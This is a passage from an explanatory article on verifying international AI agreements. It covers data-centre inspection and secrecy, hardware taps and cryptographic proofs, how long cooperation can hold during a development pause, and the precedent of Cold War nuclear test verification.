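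Inspection is harder to reconcile with secrecy for AI than for missiles in one respect, because a missile silo has one purpose while the same data centre may run both a chatbot and intelligence analysis. An inspector who confirmed that a training run had stayed below a limit might also learn how fast the country could assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks were and how its best laboratory organised its work.

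Engineers try to solve this by controlling what leaves the developer's facility. In Cankaya's design, confidential data stays there, even in encrypted form, and the other government receives hashes and an answer in an agreed format. The developer gets a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can look for stolen information. An article in Lawfare describes the more general cryptographic idea, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and proves the answer is correct without showing the data. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup until they mature.

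These methods protect individual records better than patterns. *Proving the Negative* warns that a long series of individually harmless reports could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A future AI system might also extract more information from stored reports than anyone can today. Governments could reduce the danger by reporting less often, rounding the figures and deleting old records, but each step would make cheating somewhat easier.

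The states can also choose how intrusive their checks are. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), who studied arms control agreements, list the main choices: how many kinds of inspection to allow, how much inspectors may see, whether inspectors come from the other party or an independent body, and whether visits are automatic or made on request. For a test of one model, a single visit to a machine used only for that test would reveal far less than permanent monitoring of a data centre.

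### Whether verification will come too late

Leading models change every few months, while much of the verification technology will take years to develop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a pause in frontier development. As computers improve during the pause, a country that cheats in secret needs less time to reach the point where development stopped, so the other country has less time to respond. In one example, both countries have reason to keep cooperating only until month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions and isn't a forecast, but checks that are good enough at the start of a pause could become inadequate before it ends.

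Oxford Martin AIGI's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful. It finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with serious effort, could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years. So far, the public evidence of effort is mainly research papers and pilots on a few servers.

Governments could act before the technology is ready. They could begin with inspections and interviews, which need political consent more than new inventions. They could also add equipment to existing data centres instead of waiting for new chips. Cankaya wants a system that workers could install within weeks or months using parts already on the market. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* later reported that researchers had mostly agreed on a basic version that doesn't require trusting either side's chips. If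 monitors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner can switch them off, and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. This crude fallback works today, but few owners would accept it outside an emergency.

The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. The United States and the Soviet Union did similar work on nuclear tests, but only years after signing a treaty. The 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but for years American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough and suspected violations. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with a new protocol on verification. An equivalent exercise for AI could be small. American and Chinese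 engineers would install taps on a few servers running an open-weight model, and each team would try to cheat while the other tried to catch it.
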